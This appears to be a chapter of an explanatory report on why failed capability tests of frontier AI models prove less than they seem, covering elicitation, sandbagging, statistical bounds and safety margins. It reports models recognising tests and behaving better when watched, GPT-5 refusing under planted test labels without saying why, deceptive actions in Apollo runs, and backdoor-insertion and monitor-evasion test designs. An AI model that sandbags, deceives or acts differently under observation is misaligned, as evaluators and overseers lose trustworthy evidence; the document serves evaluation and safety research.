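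METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified the exact METR task in one run, but named the wrong test or organisation in others. In a forum post, Ivanov quotes a further experiment from METR's full report, in which METR planted false labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when the label indicated a test of dangerous cyber abilities, but rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. A refusal is visible, unlike a deliberately wrong answer, but a tester who saw only the refusal wouldn't know what had caused it.

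Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception more generally and found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs designed to provoke them, compared with 8% for OpenAI's earlier o3. GPT-5 was less likely to act deceptively in runs where it mentioned being tested. This correlation suggests that it may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

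METR's conclusion also depends on information from OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no elicitation method that would drastically improve the results. METR says these answers made it more confident, but an outside evaluator can't easily verify them. METR did not use rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging. It thought a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, but that GPT-5 was probably far from able to do so undetected. METR expects to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning, as models approach more dangerous levels of ability.

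By June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was less willing to trust good behaviour. Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions, which would weaken the kind of evidence METR had relied on for GPT-5.

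## What a model's failure on a test does and does not show

A model that sandbags fails a test it could have passed. A model that tries its best may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, yet developers often cite failures as evidence that a model is safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument, meaning a case that the model couldn't do something dangerous even if it were motivated to and nothing else stopped it. In full, the argument runs like this:

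1. Skilled evaluators tried hard to get the model to do a task, and it failed.
2. The task is no harder than the dangerous activity it stands in for.
3. Nobody else will get more out of the model than the evaluators did.
4. The model wasn't hiding an ability that the evaluators' training would have missed.
5. So the model can't do the dangerous activity for the people we worry about.

Google DeepMind made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company reasoned that a model would have to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and understand its own situation well enough to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind tested for both abilities with substitute tasks and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

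*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on this safety case, objects that the claims that the model lacks each of the two abilities rest on the same method of testing. A flaw in that method could make both tests wrong. If each test had a 10% chance of missing an ability, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. With a shared flaw, the chance could be close to 10%, so the second test would add little protection.

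### Whether the test resembles the real task

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a safe task that resembles the real situation, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result to the real situation. In one example, the risk is that a model inserts backdoors (hidden flaws) into its developer's code. Researchers give the model programming problems, prompt it to insert backdoors without a monitor noticing, and use the results to estimate how many it could insert in a real deployment.

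An easy test makes a failure more informative and a success less informative. AISI's simulated company network had no defenders, so a model that failed there would probably also have failed against a defended network. A test can also accidentally be harder than the real task. For example, Mythos Preview got stuck in "Cooling Tower" before it reached the industrial equipment.

The tests may also cover the wrong abilities. METR's tasks measure general work on a computer, and in its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) acknowledges that they would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including that the substitute task is valid and that elicitation was adequate. They argue that developers can't yet justify many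 of these assumptions well.

### Whether someone else could do better

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds detail to Redwood Research's comparison of evaluators with attackers. Attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Evaluators may match an attacker in two of these and fall short in the third. For instance, an evaluator who stopped AISI's hacking exercises at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with no special skill could do by paying for a longer run.

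A lone attacker may benefit from a better harness that someone publishes next year, but evaluators can use it too. A developer that still controls the model can repeat the tests with the new harness and respond to a worrying result. Once the developer has released the weights, it can repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

### Whether training would have revealed the ability

If a model might be deliberately underperforming on a test, evaluators can train it on the task. Redwood Research points out that this works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, if training penalises it for doing so, and if that penalty is enough to change its behaviour.

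Small sets of tasks make the first condition doubtful. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on one test task, which is to collude with another model. It may lack the ability, or it may be hiding only that ability, in which case the five training tasks would not have exposed it.

The second condition fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so training such an agent to imitate people could make it perform worse. But evaluators can spend a week judging an action that took the model five minutes. Redwood Research therefore suggests this may become a serious problem only when models are far better than people.

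As for the third condition, the experiments with password-locked models suggest that training usually removes underperformance when evaluators have good examples. But a model that held back on only a few tasks in a large training set would incur little penalty and might keep doing it.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores with those of earlier models or with its own results on similar tasks. A model that hides one ability may score suspiciously low. If it hides many, developers are more likely to remove the behaviour in ordinary training, because they want a capable model. Comparing scores is a weak check for unfamiliar abilities, such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

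### What a run of failures can rule out

Even if all the premises hold, the number of attempts limits what a failure can show. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

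The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After thirty failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could expect from 1,000 attempts if the true rate were at the upper bound.

| Failures, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
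| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Evaluators would need almost 60,000 failures to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. Running that many trials is feasible for short questions but not for simulated attacks that use up to 100 million tokens each.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has seen in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest a higher rate than the real one. It gives only an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, readers of AI test results need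 to ask how good the elicitation was. If a model fails ten thousand times with a bad prompt, we can put a tight upper bound on its success rate with that prompt, but we learn almost nothing about how it would do with a better one.

How much a low success rate matters depends on the attack. If one success is enough and failures do the attacker little harm, a 0.3% success rate may be too high. If an attack has twelve steps and the attacker gets only one try at each, even a 50% chance per step gives an overall chance of about 0.02%. METR's 2024 protocol uses average success rates partly because most of its tasks are routine ones that a model would have to do reliably to operate on its own. METR says it would want a different approach for tasks such as building a biological weapon, where one success among many attempts could be a disaster.

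### Why similar attempts count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that each attempt provides new information. Test prompts often come in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) corrects for this with the design effect, a standard tool in survey research:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

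where m is the average number of attempts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. So 300 failures count as about 88, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If the correlation is 1, the 300 attempts count as only 12, one for each family. The formula is an approximation, but it gives a reasonable idea of the size of the problem.

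A tester who has seen only failures can't estimate ρ from them, because the results don't vary. The tester has to take the value from other models or tasks, and should probably choose a high one.

Repeated runs of the same task raise the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's advice to average the answers to each question first and then calculate the uncertainty from those averages. METR suggests a related rule for its own score, weighting each family of tasks by the logarithm of the number of tasks in it, so going from 10 tasks to 100 only doubles a family's influence.

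### Learning from near misses

Averages over prompts can also hide a few very effective ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which only four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But one of those four worked in about half of the responses Anthropic sampled, and an attacker who found it could use it again.

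Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how effective the best prompt will be before anyone finds it. They measure the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, even if the model refuses when they try it. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they test more prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that, for large n, it roughly follows

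−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten most effective prompts in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q is 10⁻⁶ at 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ at 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, Q will be about 0.2% at 10,000 prompts and 1.7% at 100,000. A tester who saw 1,000 refusals could therefore still have good reason to expect trouble after release.

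Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, some based on only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts of the most effective prompt were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off.

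The forecasts are more useful than a count of refusals, but they apply only to attackers who keep drawing prompts from the same source. A real attacker can learn from failed attempts and change tactics.

### How evaluators can check their own effort

AISI's protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a baseline to show what the elicitation added, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot study. They also have to prevent data from leaking between training and test tasks, and allow for differences between the two sets. Otherwise an improvement may work only on the tasks they used to develop it, which was a concern with Palisade's hacking agent.

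Researchers also look for and fix gross failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and try prompting methods that might help. AISI has them report both the methods that worked and those that didn't, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. This record is especially valuable for arguing that a model lacks a capability, because it shows how hard researchers tried to raise a low score.

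A checklist can't tell evaluators how much ability they have still missed. For that, guidelines from METR (2024) have them read the records of failed runs and sort the causes:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work for almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
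- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on a separate set of development tasks but leave any that appear in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that could do harm elsewhere. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may treat these as spurious, or try to reduce them during development and then accept what remains.

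METR's guidelines treat a run that stops early because of a badly chosen limit as a bug. Many failures in the early hacking tests would therefore count as spurious, because the models ran out of turns. A low score caused by such failures suggests that the model has much more ability than the score reflects. If nearly all the remaining failures are real, the gap between the score and the model's ability is probably smaller.

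The guidelines also list warning signs. A model that often fails easy tasks may have a poor harness. If a model does much better on the development tasks than on the final test, its agent may be fitted too closely to the development tasks. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to improve on the results.

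METR thinks that if a developer's team can't make large gains in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and better methods may appear later. METR also warns that evaluators can misclassify failures, which could make the final estimate too low or too high.

METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) still directs people who test AI agents to METR's example protocol, among other sources. Outsiders also need to see an evaluator's effort to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to describe their elicitation methods. If the details are too sensitive to publish, an outside party should confirm that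 the work was rigorous.

### Leaving room for later improvements

A careful test measures what people can get from a model now, but they may get more from it later if the developer builds a better harness before the next test or a thief fine-tunes stolen weights. METR's protocol therefore has evaluators add a safety margin to the measured score before they compare it with a threshold.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed these gains as equivalent increases in training computation. One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than twentyfold.

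The range of five to twenty times is a rough guide, because many of the figures are minimums and the gains vary widely by task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the training computation would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. A developer who used a factor of 20 for every ability would leave far too small a margin for some and far too large a margin for others.

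These figures also don't carry over directly to current models. One of the improvements was asking the model to reason step by step, which reasoning models now do by default, so a developer shouldn't count that gain again. Davidson and colleagues also didn't know how large the total gain from several improvements would be. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel extended the analysis for SaferAI to estimate how fast such gains grow, but they found the data insufficient and called for experiments.

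More recent studies, such as those of token budgets and Astra's harnesses, usually report gains in points. Converting these gains to training computation would require knowing how each score rises as developers train larger models.

METR tentatively concluded from its GPT-4 experiments that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically after competent training. Later results suggest this was too optimistic. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and expected that a lot of room for improvement remained.

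### When every model looks dangerous

A margin that covers every conceivable improvement would put every capable model over the threshold. The threshold would then be of little use, since developers would either ignore it or restrict harmless models. Even a cautious limit can quickly stop being useful. In its 2024 protocol, METR considered a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely if a model's time horizon was below one hour. By August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was over two hours, though METR had changed how it calculated the figure.

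METR suggests that when a model crosses a cautious threshold, the developer should often pause and build better tests instead of adopting expensive restrictions, so a false alarm would cost much less. But a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wants. METR recognises this danger and wants independent experts to examine the new tests.

The margin can also be smaller if the developer keeps the model secure and tests it often. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and a model scores 8 hours. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and the next test is in three months, the developer might allow for a doubling, to 16 hours. If it plans to publish the weights, it might have to allow for a tenfold improvement over the years, to 80 hours. The same test result would then support keeping the weights private but count against publishing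 them. Redwood Research's advice to monitor improvements and repeat the tests works similarly, but it depends on good security.

For the most capable models, even a modest margin may reach the threshold. The objection is then partly right, because failure on tests can no longer establish that such a model is safe, and the developer has to rely on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* takes this approach. It finds that many of the objections would defeat a safety case based on inability alone but matter less when the case rests mainly on safeguards, and it argues that there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether.

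A developer can rely on safeguards instead of a model's failures on tests, but the evidence that safeguards work also comes from failures, those of the people who tried to defeat them. If a team tries 300 ways to get past a monitor and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule, and higher if the attempts were similar.
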